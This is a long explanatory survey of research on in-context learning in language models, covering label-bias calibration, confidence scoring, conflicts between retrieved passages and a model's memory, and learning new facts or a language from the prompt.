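The topics of the demonstrations can bias a model even when their labels are balanced. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-J to classify an article about video games, with "technology" as the correct label. The model labelled it "business" after demonstrations that mostly mentioned companies and "sports" after demonstrations that mostly mentioned sport, although both sets had the same labels in the same order.

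In-context calibration removes one demonstration from the prompt and has the model classify it using the rest, once with the demonstration's words in order and once with them shuffled. It repeats this for every demonstration, averages the probabilities, and divides the real input's probabilities by that average. The method needs no other data, but each new set of eight demonstrations takes 16 extra runs of the model. GPT-J's average macro-F1 across 27 datasets rose from 0.48 to 0.60 with ordinary labels and from 0.40 to 0.49 with meaningless ones.

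### Corrections on instruction-tuned models

Most of these gains come from base models. Tuned models usually have less bias to correct, as Bhatt and Ivanova found when they compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt had an instruction and two demonstrations. The table gives the average percentage-point change in accuracy on six sets of yes/no and three-way questions and on four groups of multiple-choice exam questions.

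| Correction | Base, six sets | Tuned, six sets | Base, exam questions | Tuned, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual ("N/A") | +9.6 | +2.0 | −11.0 | −0.9 |
| Batch | +11.0 | +2.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Balanced labelled sample | +11.9 | +2.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

On one set of reading questions, the labelled-sample correction raised the base model's accuracy by 28.9 points and the tuned model's by 2.1. Tuning had already raised accuracy from 59.0 to 86.6 per cent, so it had produced most of the improvement that the correction could.

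A correction estimated for one prompt and model also rarely works as well with another. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction to a different model or prompt format, it kept at least 80 per cent of its benefit in only about one case in ten. It did so in about one case in five when they applied it to a different dataset. Anyone who rewrites a prompt or upgrades the model should therefore estimate the correction again.

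Correction can still greatly improve a tuned model's scores if the subject matter creates a strong bias. On the three sets of tweets, text-davinci-002 scored 58.5 uncorrected, 57.3 with the "N/A" correction and 71.9 with the correction that used random words from the tweets. With a written instruction for the task, it scored 64.1, 56.7 and 68.1 respectively. The instruction alone gave part of the improvement that the random-word correction gave, and the "N/A" correction lowered the score with or without the instruction.

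Jang and colleagues tested in-context calibration on Llama2-Chat, the tuned version of Llama 2. It raised scores in all three groups of tasks when the labels were ordinary. With meaningless labels, it did clearly better than the older corrections, which often lowered the model's scores. Tuning strengthens a model's reliance on the usual meanings of words, as the experiments with flipped labels also suggest. The model's answer to "N/A" can't be used to measure this reliance for words in the demonstrations.

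### One answer in several wordings

An answer can also lose probability to its synonyms. Suppose the question is what a person should use to submerge themselves in water, and the choices are "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". A model may spread its probability over "bath", "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath". If the score counts only the exact words of the choices, "puddle" could rank higher even though the model gives more probability to the three bath answers combined.

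Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this can matter. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, all other wordings share the remaining 0.10. Even if every one of them meant "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45 and still lose. In general, synonyms cannot change the outcome if

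$$1 - \sum_{\ell} p(\ell \mid x) < p_1 - p_2,$$

where the sum runs over the listed choices $\ell$, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities among them.

The simplest remedy is to put the choices in the prompt. When the prompt listed them by letter and included one solved example, all six models in the study gave almost all their probability to the listed choices. But accuracy did not always rise with it. For davinci-instruct-beta, an early InstructGPT model, accuracy stayed about the same. Two base models, OPT 30B and the GPT-3 model curie, were most accurate when the prompt left the choices out and they gave the listed wordings the least probability. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 needed to see the choices to do well, probably because their tuning included many questions in that form. (FLAN-T5 had also trained on two of the three datasets.)

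Increasing the total probability that a model assigns to the answer choices makes it more likely to answer in the expected words, but no better at identifying the right choice.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also tried dividing each choice's probability by its probability without the question, which is close to contextual calibration. This helped when the prompt did not list the choices, but when the prompt listed them, it generally lowered the accuracy of FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. They advise users of tuned models to list the choices by letter and skip the division. This advice does not contradict the gains on tweets, because their questions each had different choices, while the tweets all shared the same two labels, one of which had a built-in advantage.

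Labels of different lengths cause a related problem, because the probability of a long label is a product of several token probabilities. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a correction that accounts for the whole label, whereas Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token of longer answers.

### Common words in newer models

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, traced the preference for common words to a single direction in a model's output layer, the part that converts its internal state into scores for tokens. They found it in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. In their account, the probability of the next token $w$ is approximately

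$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \propto u(w)^{\lambda}\, L(w),$$

where $u(w)$ is how often the token occurs in ordinary text, $L(w)$ is the support it gets from the context, and $\lambda$ is how much the model relies on frequency. At $\lambda = 0$ frequency has no effect, and at $\lambda = 1$ it has its full effect.

The value of $\lambda$ fell as a passage gave the model more information, and rose when the text switched to a new subject. It stayed high when the words were shuffled, so the fall depended on the passage's information rather than its length. Larger models generally relied less on frequency, as did 12 of 13 models with extra training in reasoning or mathematics. Common-token bias is therefore likely to be strongest in small models given vague prompts.

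Reducing $\lambda$ to 65 per cent of its usual value cut Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's errors on school mathematics problems by 14.3 per cent. In one problem, about sharing cookies at a party, the change let the model continue with the word "invited" instead of a comma, and it then counted the host. All nine models in a wider test improved at their best setting, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two. The adjustment also requires access to the model's internal state, so people who use a model through an online service cannot apply it.

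### A failure on computer logs

A correction can leave a model's answers as lopsided as before. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had two tuned models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B, judge whether short extracts from computer logs showed a fault. Half of the extracts did. A model that always reported a fault would be right only half the time but would have an F1 of 0.67, which looks respectable. The researchers therefore measured how often each model reported a fault, and called a result degenerate if the share was below 15 or above 85 per cent.

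They combined the two models with four sets of logs and three kinds of prompt, giving eight results for each kind of prompt. The table shows how many of these were degenerate.

| Prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Three similar labelled cases | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total of 24 | 11 | 10 | 12 |

Surprisingly, batch calibration failed even though the data were balanced, as the method assumes. A few extreme scores may have moved the average so far that most extracts stayed on one side of it. Retrieving similar labelled cases worked much better than either correction. A correction can only shift the cut-off, whereas the model can learn from a similar case what a fault looks like in that kind of log. However, some retrieved cases may have been near-copies of the extract being classified, which would make retrieval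 look better than it is.

Corrections have also done poorly in diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), a correction during those rounds fixed only 4 of 96 lopsided test conditions.

### When a service returns no probabilities

None of these corrections works directly on a service that returns only text, but a user can still test for bias by changing a detail of the prompt that should not affect the answer. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten commercial and open models rate film reviews on a five-point scale. They then reversed the numbering, so that 5 meant "very negative" instead of "very positive", and changed the labels in the demonstrations to match. The verdict changed for 8.5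 per cent of reviews with GPT-5.4 and for 19.5 per cent with Llama 4 Maverick.

Reordering the demonstrations changed between 10 and 33 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model. Moving some or all of the demonstrations after the review changed 61.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts, and moving all of them lowered its accuracy by 26 points. Current models are therefore still sensitive to the layout of a prompt, although the changed verdicts may reflect confusion as well as a preference for one answer.

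Wang and colleagues found no method that reliably corrected the bias. Contextual calibration did not reduce the effect of reversed numbering, and averaging over different orders did not help consistently. Having the model compare items in a list, instead of rating each one separately, reduced the changes from reversed numbering by 18.1 points with little loss of accuracy, but it worked less well on some models. Using fewer categories improved accuracy and stability.

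A sensible routine is to put the demonstrations before the input, in mixed order, with each label appearing equally often. The user can then rerun part of the data with the numbering reversed and have a person check the cases where the verdict changes. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, so the user should also compare how often the model gives each answer with how often that answer is correct in a small labelled sample.

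If a model gives a particular answer far more or less often than it should, adding similar labelled cases to the prompt is worth trying before anything more elaborate. Patel and colleagues did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, using only its written answers. On one set of logs, the share of extracts it reported as faults fell from 92.0 to 56.7 per cent, close to the true 50, and F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.94. On another set, the share barely changed, from 18.0 to 17.3 per cent, so the method is worth checking separately on each kind of data.

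## Judging how far to trust the answer and the passage

Even after correcting for label bias, the user needs a confidence score to judge how likely an answer is to be right, and evidence that the model's past scores matched its accuracy. If the passage names Ortega but the model learned Berg in training, the user must also decide which source to trust. Confidence scores can help with that decision too, but they are easy to misuse.

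### Measuring confidence calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers.

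Suppose a model gives 40 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 28 right, and gives 60 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 36 right. Its accuracy is 0.7 in the upper bin and 0.6 in the lower one, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.08.

A low ECE does not make the scores useful. This model is right 64 times in 100, so it could report 0.64 for every answer and have an ECE of zero, but the scores would not help the user tell its better answers from its worse ones. ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end.

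The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared gap between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

The model in the example scores 0.244. Reporting 0.64 every time would score 0.230. Reporting each group's actual accuracy, 0.7 and 0.6, would score 0.228, the best of the three, because it is calibrated and also distinguishes the two groups. But the Brier score also tends to fall as a model gets more answers right, so a difference between two models' scores may reflect accuracy as well as calibration.

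### Three ways to get a confidence score

Token probability is the probability the model assigned to its answer, averaged over tokens so that long answers are not penalized. Agreement is the share of repeated, randomly sampled responses that give the most common answer. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when prompted to rate its confidence in the answer. Any service can supply stated confidence, but token probability requires access to the model's probabilities, and agreement requires extra runs.

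*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* compared two measures of confidence, token probability and agreement over ten samples, using closed-book questions and code-davinci-002. Agreement had the lower expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, on Natural Questions (0.143 against 0.189) and HotpotQA (0.207 against 0.250), but token probability had a much lower error on TriviaQA (0.038 against 0.119). Both measures were good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On Natural Questions, about 40 per cent of all answers were right, but this rose to 83.1 per cent among the tenth of answers with the highest token probability and 77.0 per cent among the tenth with the most agreement.

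More demonstrations made the model more accurate but no better calibrated. Increasing them from 2 to 64 raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 37.0 to 42.8 per cent. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.117 with 2 demonstrations to a peak of 0.244 with 8, then fell to 0.134 with 64. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* attributes most of the error to overconfidence. Some of that overconfidence may come from exact-match scoring, which marks confident, correct answers as wrong when they are worded unexpectedly.

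### Instruction tuning and confidence

Code-davinci-002 is a base model, and tuning can make calibration worse. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tuned LLaMA-7B on several instruction datasets and measured the ECE of its token probabilities. The test tasks were continuing ordinary text, producing facts from Wikipedia and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Instruction tuning worsened calibration on all three, and instructions written by another model worsened it more than those written by people. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so a loss of knowledge does not explain the result.

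Further training on human preferences left calibration roughly unchanged, but Kapoor and colleagues (2024) later reported that such training distorts a model's probabilities. The tuning experiments also covered only one model, with 7 billion parameters. Larger models were generally better calibrated, and FLAN-T5's calibration improved steadily from its smallest version to its largest.

Some large tuned models of 2026 state their confidence quite accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions without any passages. Some questions were close to unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and reporting 25 per cent confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103 and GPT-5 scored 0.117, but five models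 did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7 per cent of the time. If its confidence had been 82.7 per cent on every question, it would have scored 0.143, so its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

A model that is well calibrated on one task may not be on another. On chemistry questions in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.027, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models whose confidence scores clustered at the top of the scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE on filling gaps in proofs of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the other models did worse.

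### How a passage changes confidence

A model should become less confident when its passages contradict each other, but the four small open models that *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested did not. Each model had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and gave an answer and a percentage for its confidence after reading three retrieved passages. The average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was above 0.4 for every model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 55 to 57 per cent of the time, where chance is 50.

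To find the cause, the team compared a correct passage on its own with the same passage plus two others. Adding two false passages raised ECE the most, by an average of 31.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 35.1 per cent for a distilled DeepSeek model, while stated confidence stayed about the same. Adding two merely unhelpful passages made the models more confident, even when they had nothing to do with the question.

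The way of measuring confidence can reverse the result. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, used passages that either contained the answer or only resembled ones that did. These are Brier scores for a Llama model on English questions:

| Passages in the prompt | Stated confidence | Agreement over 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.127 |
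| Ten without the answer | 0.139 | 0.192 |
| One with the answer, nine without | 0.208 | 0.026 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that passages without the answer make calibration worse. In this table, calibration got worse when measured by agreement but improved when measured by stated confidence, as it did with the three other wordings they tried. Both measures improved when one of the ten passages contained the answer. Zhou and colleagues left out refusals, so the rows may cover different questions.

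In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) reports a small test of current commercial models. The models searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. The folder held either just the documents needed or many others as well. The middle columns of the table cover answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence. The last column gives the ECE for all answers, calculated from the paper's four confidence bands.

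| Model | Folder | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | ECE, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Needed documents | 98.5 | 82.9 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Everything | 98.4 | 81.4 | 0.19 |
| Fable 5 | Needed documents | 94.5 | 94.8 | 0.05 |
| Fable 5 | Everything | 93.5 | 88.9 | 0.10 |

When given only the documents it needed, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90 per cent, so a user could not have used the confidence figure to pick out the 21 wrong ones. The true gap between confidence and accuracy is probably smaller, because the scoring program marked some right answers wrong, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". In a provisional rescoring of all six models in the study, the share of wrong answers that had a confidence of at least 80 per cent fell from 72 to about 50 per cent.

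The extra documents made evidence harder to find, which is a different problem from a passage that gives a false answer. The findings on how false passages affect confidence come from Liu and colleagues, who tested much smaller models.

Good evidence can also help a model judge how certain a claim is. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at assigning scientific claims to the right confidence category from 48.7 to 89.3 per cent. These categories describe confidence in the claim, not in the model's own answer, and some of the pages the model found may have stated the category outright.

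### Should a model always follow the passage?

There is a good case for a model always following the document it is given. The user chose the document, or at least the collection it came from, and can check an answer against it, which nobody can do with a model's weights. The document is also often newer than the model. A model that makes exceptions is harder to predict, and some of its exceptions will be mistakes.

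The argument against always following the passage is that users normally want the right answer, and some passages are wrong. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call the alternative situated faithfulness, which means giving the right answer whether the passage is right or wrong. To do this, the model has to follow the passage when its own memory is wrong and resist the passage when the passage is wrong.

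The benefit of judging when to reject a passage depends on how often the passages are wrong. Suppose 90 per cent are right and the model's memory is right half the time. Always following the passage gives at most 90 per cent accuracy, and perfect judgement would add 5 points. If only half the passages were right, it would add 25.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how far models are from that ideal. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a real excerpt containing the answer. They altered the answers in the excerpts by varying amounts, so a dose might be 1.5 or 10 times the true one. The table gives percentages for two situations in which only one source was right.

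| Model | Memory right: kept it | Memory right: followed the false passage | Passage right: followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 79.3 |

The paper's headline claim that models override correct knowledge more than 60 per cent of the time is true only of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Claude Opus did so half as often and still accepted correct passages as readily as GPT-4o, so a model can resist false passages without becoming less likely to accept correct ones. The data contain some errors. One published example gives the Olympic record for 10,000-metre speed skating as 49.45 seconds, but the race takes more than 12 minutes.

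The models were less likely to follow an altered value the further it was from the truth, and less likely to follow any passage when the answer they gave without it had a high token probability. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the chance of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. GPT-4 followed passages less often when the prompt allowed "reasonable judgment", and its confidence in its own answer then had more effect on whether it followed them.

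### Letting the model or a rule decide

Huang and colleagues tested ways to improve on this. They asked each question twice, once with a correct passage and once with a false one, and averaged the two accuracies. Some of the false passages were real Reddit posts with factual mistakes. A model that knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions can score at most $(1+k)/2$, because with a false passage it can answer only the questions it already knows. The table gives average scores, in per cent, over six sets of questions.

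| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only, no passage | 59.0 | 70.8 | 47.4 |
| Ordinary prompt with the passage | 51.7 | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Memory if its token probability exceeds 0.5, otherwise the passage | 66.9 | 74.3 | 58.7 |
| Model warned and left to judge (better of two prompts) | 69.5 | 78.1 | 55.7 |

When half the passages were false, GPT-4o did worse reading them under an ordinary prompt than it would have done by ignoring them all. It did best when the prompt warned that the passage might be wrong and let the model judge for itself. Llama-3-8B did better with the fixed rule. In one case it correctly listed Richard Daley's years as mayor of Chicago, then accepted a false passage describing him as mayor of Philadelphia.

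Few search systems return false passages half the time, and which method scores higher depends on the share of passages that are correct. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o with the ordinary prompt scored 96.0 per cent with correct passages and 23.3 with false ones, while the fixed rule scored 93.0 and 88.0. The rule is better unless more than about 96 per cent of the passages are correct. On Huang and colleagues' sample from ClashEval, the ordinary prompt scored 84.7 and 24.7 and the rule scored 61.6 and 40.6, so the ordinary prompt is better once 41 per cent of the passages are correct. These thresholds differ mostly because GPT-4o already knew more of the TriviaQA answers, with a closed-book accuracy of 90.7 per cent compared with 39.0 on ClashEval.

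### Comparing confidence with and without the passage

A fixed threshold ignores how confident the model is after reading. Wu and colleagues tried a rule that uses both scores:

1. Ask the question closed-book, and record the answer and its average token probability $p_0$.
2. Ask it again with the passage, and record the new answer and its probability $p_1$.
3. Keep the closed-book answer if $p_0 > p_1$. Otherwise use the open-book answer.

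The difficulty is that $p_1$ is nearly always high. Copying a name from a passage is easy whether or not the passage is true, so open-book probabilities cluster near 1 while closed-book ones are spread out. A second version of the rule therefore compares ranks. It keeps the closed-book answer if

$$F_0(p_0) > F_1(p_1),$$

where $F_0(p_0)$ is the share of the model's closed-book answers with a probability below $p_0$, and $F_1(p_1)$ is the equivalent share for open-book answers.

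Suppose a model's closed-book answer is "Anna Berg", with a probability of 0.80, and its open-book answer is "Luis Ortega", with a probability of 0.95. Berg's probability is higher than those of 70 per cent of the model's closed-book answers, while Ortega's is higher than those of only 40 per cent of its open-book answers. A method that compares the probabilities directly selects Ortega, but one that compares these percentile ranks selects Berg.

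With the two kinds of conflict weighted equally, GPT-4o was right 61.5 per cent of the time without a rule, 69.3 per cent when the rule compared probabilities and 75.4 per cent when it compared ranks. But when the passage was right, comparing ranks also made the model keep a wrong answer from memory more often, about 17 per cent of the time compared with about 4 per cent without a rule.

Comparing ranks also doesn't account for how reliable the passages are overall. If the two ranks are unrelated, the rule will choose memory about half the time, whether 50 or 99 per cent of the passages are right. Huang and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which memory is very accurate and half the passages are false. Even a low-ranked answer from memory may then be more likely to be right than a top-ranked answer from a passage.

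Both versions can fail on facts that change. A model trained before the handover at Halden Motors may be very confident about Berg, and nothing in its weights could lower that confidence. Liu and colleagues propose that a model fall back on memory whenever the retrieved passages include a false one, since it cannot reliably tell which passage is true. If a search returned both the announcement about Ortega and an old profile of Berg, a model following that policy would give the outdated name.

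Better calibration does not necessarily make a model choose the right source, since a well-calibrated model may still give every answer the same confidence. When Huang and colleagues rescaled Llama-3-8B's confidence to reduce its expected calibration error (ECE), the average score was 60.8 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent from tuning the threshold alone, and the score on TriviaQA fell.

A user who wants such a rule should tune its threshold on questions with known answers and passages from the real search system, so that the sample has a realistic share of bad passages. Questions about things that change should bypass the rule and go to the newest trusted document. If the service returns no token probabilities, agreement can replace them. With a tuned threshold it gave Llama-3-8B an average of 60.7 per cent, practically the same as token probability. (Some decoding methods make a similar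 comparison at every token, but they need access to the model's probabilities.)

### Searching only when memory is likely to fail

A system can also decide whether to fetch a passage. Mallen and colleagues (2023), who created PopQA, proposed adaptive retrieval, which searches only when the popularity of a question's subject falls below a threshold. The model answers questions about more popular subjects from memory, which saves a search and avoids the risk of a misleading result. Models are also more likely to keep their own answer when a passage contradicts it if the subject is popular, so the skipped searches would often have changed little.

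The threshold has to suit the model. On Huang and colleagues' sample of PopQA, GPT-4o answered 81.0 per cent of the questions correctly closed-book and Llama-3-8B answered 43.0 per cent, so a subject safe to leave to GPT-4o's memory may not be safe to leave to Llama-3-8B's.

Unnecessary searches may also do less harm than the idea implies. When Canedo let models combine supplied facts with their own knowledge, their average F1 was 0.299 with no facts, 0.627 with the correct ones and 0.231 with facts about something unrelated. Supplying facts would therefore raise the average F1 if they were the correct ones more than about 17 per cent of the time and unrelated otherwise. Facts that contradict the truth would do more harm than unrelated ones, so the threshold would be higher for a collection that may contain forgeries.

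A subject's popularity is a poor guide to whether a model knows facts that change. GPT-4o answered only 8.8 per cent of ClashEval's news questions without a passage, though many news stories concern well-known people and organisations. A system using a popularity threshold would search for an obscure footballer's birthplace, which never changes, but rely on the model's memory for the head of a famous company, who may have changed.

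## Teaching facts and skills the model never learned

If Halden Motors was founded after a model's training ended, a news item in the prompt that names Luis Ortega as its head is the model's only source on who runs it. The model has no stored name to override, and copying "Ortega" from the item is easy. It is harder to use the new fact to answer questions that the item doesn't answer directly, and harder still to learn a skill from the prompt, such as a language or an unfamiliar set of rules.

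### One update and its reach

A new fact should change the answers that depend on it and leave the rest alone. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* tested this on FEVER, a set of claims to judge true or false, and zsRE, a set of short factual questions. For each item, the researchers picked a target answer that differed from the model's own. On FEVER this was the opposite verdict, and on zsRE it was a smaller model's answer. They put an update supporting the target in the prompt and asked the question again in different words. They also asked unrelated questions, with and without an update in the prompt.

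Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, either all ordinary questions and answers or a mix of these and the two kinds described earlier, in which an update either changed the answer or was irrelevant to it. The table gives percentages.

| Demonstrations | Adopted the update, FEVER | Adopted the update, zsRE | Unrelated accuracy, FEVER | Unrelated accuracy, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 44.2 | 92.9 | 85.1 → 84.9 | 40.0 → 39.7 |
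| Ordinary and relevant updates | 100.0 | 99.9 | 83.9 → 48.6 | 39.7 → 11.6 |
| Ordinary, relevant and irrelevant updates | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.0 → 83.5 | 40.6 → 40.1 |

Demonstrations in which every update was relevant taught the model to use any update it saw. Its accuracy on unrelated FEVER claims fell to 48.6 per cent, about what guessing would give. Adding demonstrations with irrelevant updates almost completely fixed this.

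The choice of demonstrations had a similar effect on simple answer replacement. In an appendix to the same study, code-davinci-002 followed the context on Natural Questions 85.4 per cent of the time after altered demonstrations, but only 25.4 per cent after true ones.

The targeted test was easier than real use in two ways. A reworded question still tests the same fact, so a high score does not show that the model can work out what follows from that fact. The unrelated questions were drawn at random, so few are likely to have resembled the update. A model might correctly ignore news about Halden Motors when answering a question about volcanoes, yet wrongly apply it to a question about a rival carmaker.

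Zheng and colleagues (2023) used harder unrelated questions in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* Their method, in-context knowledge editing, puts the new fact in the prompt after three kinds of demonstration. "Copy" demonstrations repeat an update, "update" demonstrations apply it to a reworded question, and "retain" demonstrations keep the old answer to a question about a neighbouring fact. The method was about as successful as techniques that edit a model's weights, and it caused fewer unwanted changes to similar facts.

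### Questions that need a second fact

To answer "Where was the head of Halden Motors born?", a model has to take Ortega's name from the prompt and then find the birthplace in its memory. Researchers call this a multi-hop question. In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zhong and colleagues wrote multi-hop questions whose answers should change when one fact is edited. Models with edited weights could usually recall the new fact but failed badly on the questions that followed from it.

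Their alternative, MeLLo, left the model's weights unchanged and kept the new facts in a separate store. The model split the question into steps, gave a provisional answer to each, and checked it against the most relevant fact in the store. This worked much better than editing the weights. At each step, the model only had to detect whether one fact contradicted one answer.

Results from *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* suggest why splitting the question helps. On HotpotQA, whose questions need at least two steps, the model answered 18.0 per cent of the full questions correctly. When the researchers asked the steps separately, it answered 40.1 per cent of the first steps and 43.3 per cent of the second correctly. If success on the two steps were independent, it would get both right 17.4 per cent of the time. That is close to its score on the full questions, so missing facts could explain most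 of the low score.

Demonstrations with written-out reasoning raised the score to 25.2 per cent. Adding the first sub-question, written by a person, raised it to 30.0, and adding the correct answer to that sub-question raised it to 44.3, almost the same as the model's score on the second step alone. The model seems to have used the supplied fact about as well as it could, and most of its remaining errors probably came from not knowing the second fact, which the prompt did not supply.

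Those supplied facts were true, but reasoning from a premise that contradicts memory is harder. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* found that models often relied on memory alone when a question required them to combine such a premise with stored knowledge. A user with a multi-hop question should therefore supply both facts where possible, or ask for the first answer before asking the second question.

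### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Developers can also teach a model new facts by fine-tuning it, or further training it on a small collection of text. The facts stay in the weights, but the model may be unable to use them flexibly. Berglund and colleagues (2023) named one such failure the reversal curse. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B.

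In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned a model on a set of invented facts or put the same facts in its prompt. Some of the facts used nonsense words, so the model could not rely on what it already knew. With the facts in the prompt, the model handled reversals almost perfectly, while the fine-tuned model mostly failed. The prompt also gave better results on simple deductions, such as concluding that all A are C from "all A are B" and "all B are C."

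Next-token prediction is a likely explanation. Training on "Luis Ortega runs Halden Motors" teaches the model to predict "Halden Motors" after "Luis Ortega", but the model never has to predict Ortega's name from the company's. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model reads all of it before answering, so it can find either name given the other.

A model's recall of a fine-tuned fact can also depend on the text that surrounded the fact during training. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on short texts containing several facts each, then asked about the facts in the order they appeared. Performance dropped for facts near the end of a text, by up to 38.3 per cent on a measure of similarity in meaning and 56.0 per cent on a measure of shared wording.

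The later facts were in the weights, but the model needed a cue to retrieve them. When the researchers put the preceding part of the training text before the question, the probability of the correct answer almost recovered. This text did not contain the answer, so the model could not have copied it.

Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to how training assigns credit. Suppose an article describes the Halden Motors factory and then names Ortega as chief executive. When the model learns to predict "Ortega", it attends to both the company's name and the words about the factory, so training associates the answer with the two together. A later question contains only the company's name, which the model may still associate more strongly with Anna Berg. The researchers prove that one training step can have this effect in a simplified transformer that attends to one relevant token and one incidental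 one.

The obvious remedies did not work. Splitting the texts into single sentences slightly improved recall of later facts but made recall of early ones much worse, probably because a sentence on its own may not show who "he" refers to. Training on several paraphrases lowered recall of facts throughout the texts.

A developer who has only a few documents will usually get better results by putting them in the prompt than by fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning can still be the better choice for a skill that needs thousands of examples, or when the material is too long to include with every question. Developers can also combine the two. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the facts in its prompt and write out reversals and other inferences, then added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set generalised much better than fine-tuning on the original data.

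### A language from one grammar book

*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), known as MTOB, tests whether a model can learn a language's vocabulary and grammar from a prompt and apply them to new sentences. The language is Kalamang, spoken by fewer than 200 people in western New Guinea. Almost no Kalamang text exists online, so a model should know next to nothing about the language from training. The materials are a linguist's grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and a few hundred sentences with translations.

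The researchers scored translations with chrF, which compares short strings of characters with those in a reference translation and runs from 0 to 100. The best model they tested reached 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction. One of the researchers, who had learned Kalamang from the same materials, scored 51.6 and 57.0. Early models could fit only selected parts of the book into their prompts. Google later gave Gemini 1.5 the whole book and reported that it translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner.

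*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences to test whether Gemini had learned from the explanations. Nearly all of the benefit came from the example sentences, and the explanations added little or nothing. A small conventional translation model trained on the sentences did about as well as the large model with the book.

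A summary of the language's grammatical features did help models with more explicitly linguistic tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. But for translation, translated sentences are a better use of limited prompt space than explanations of grammar.

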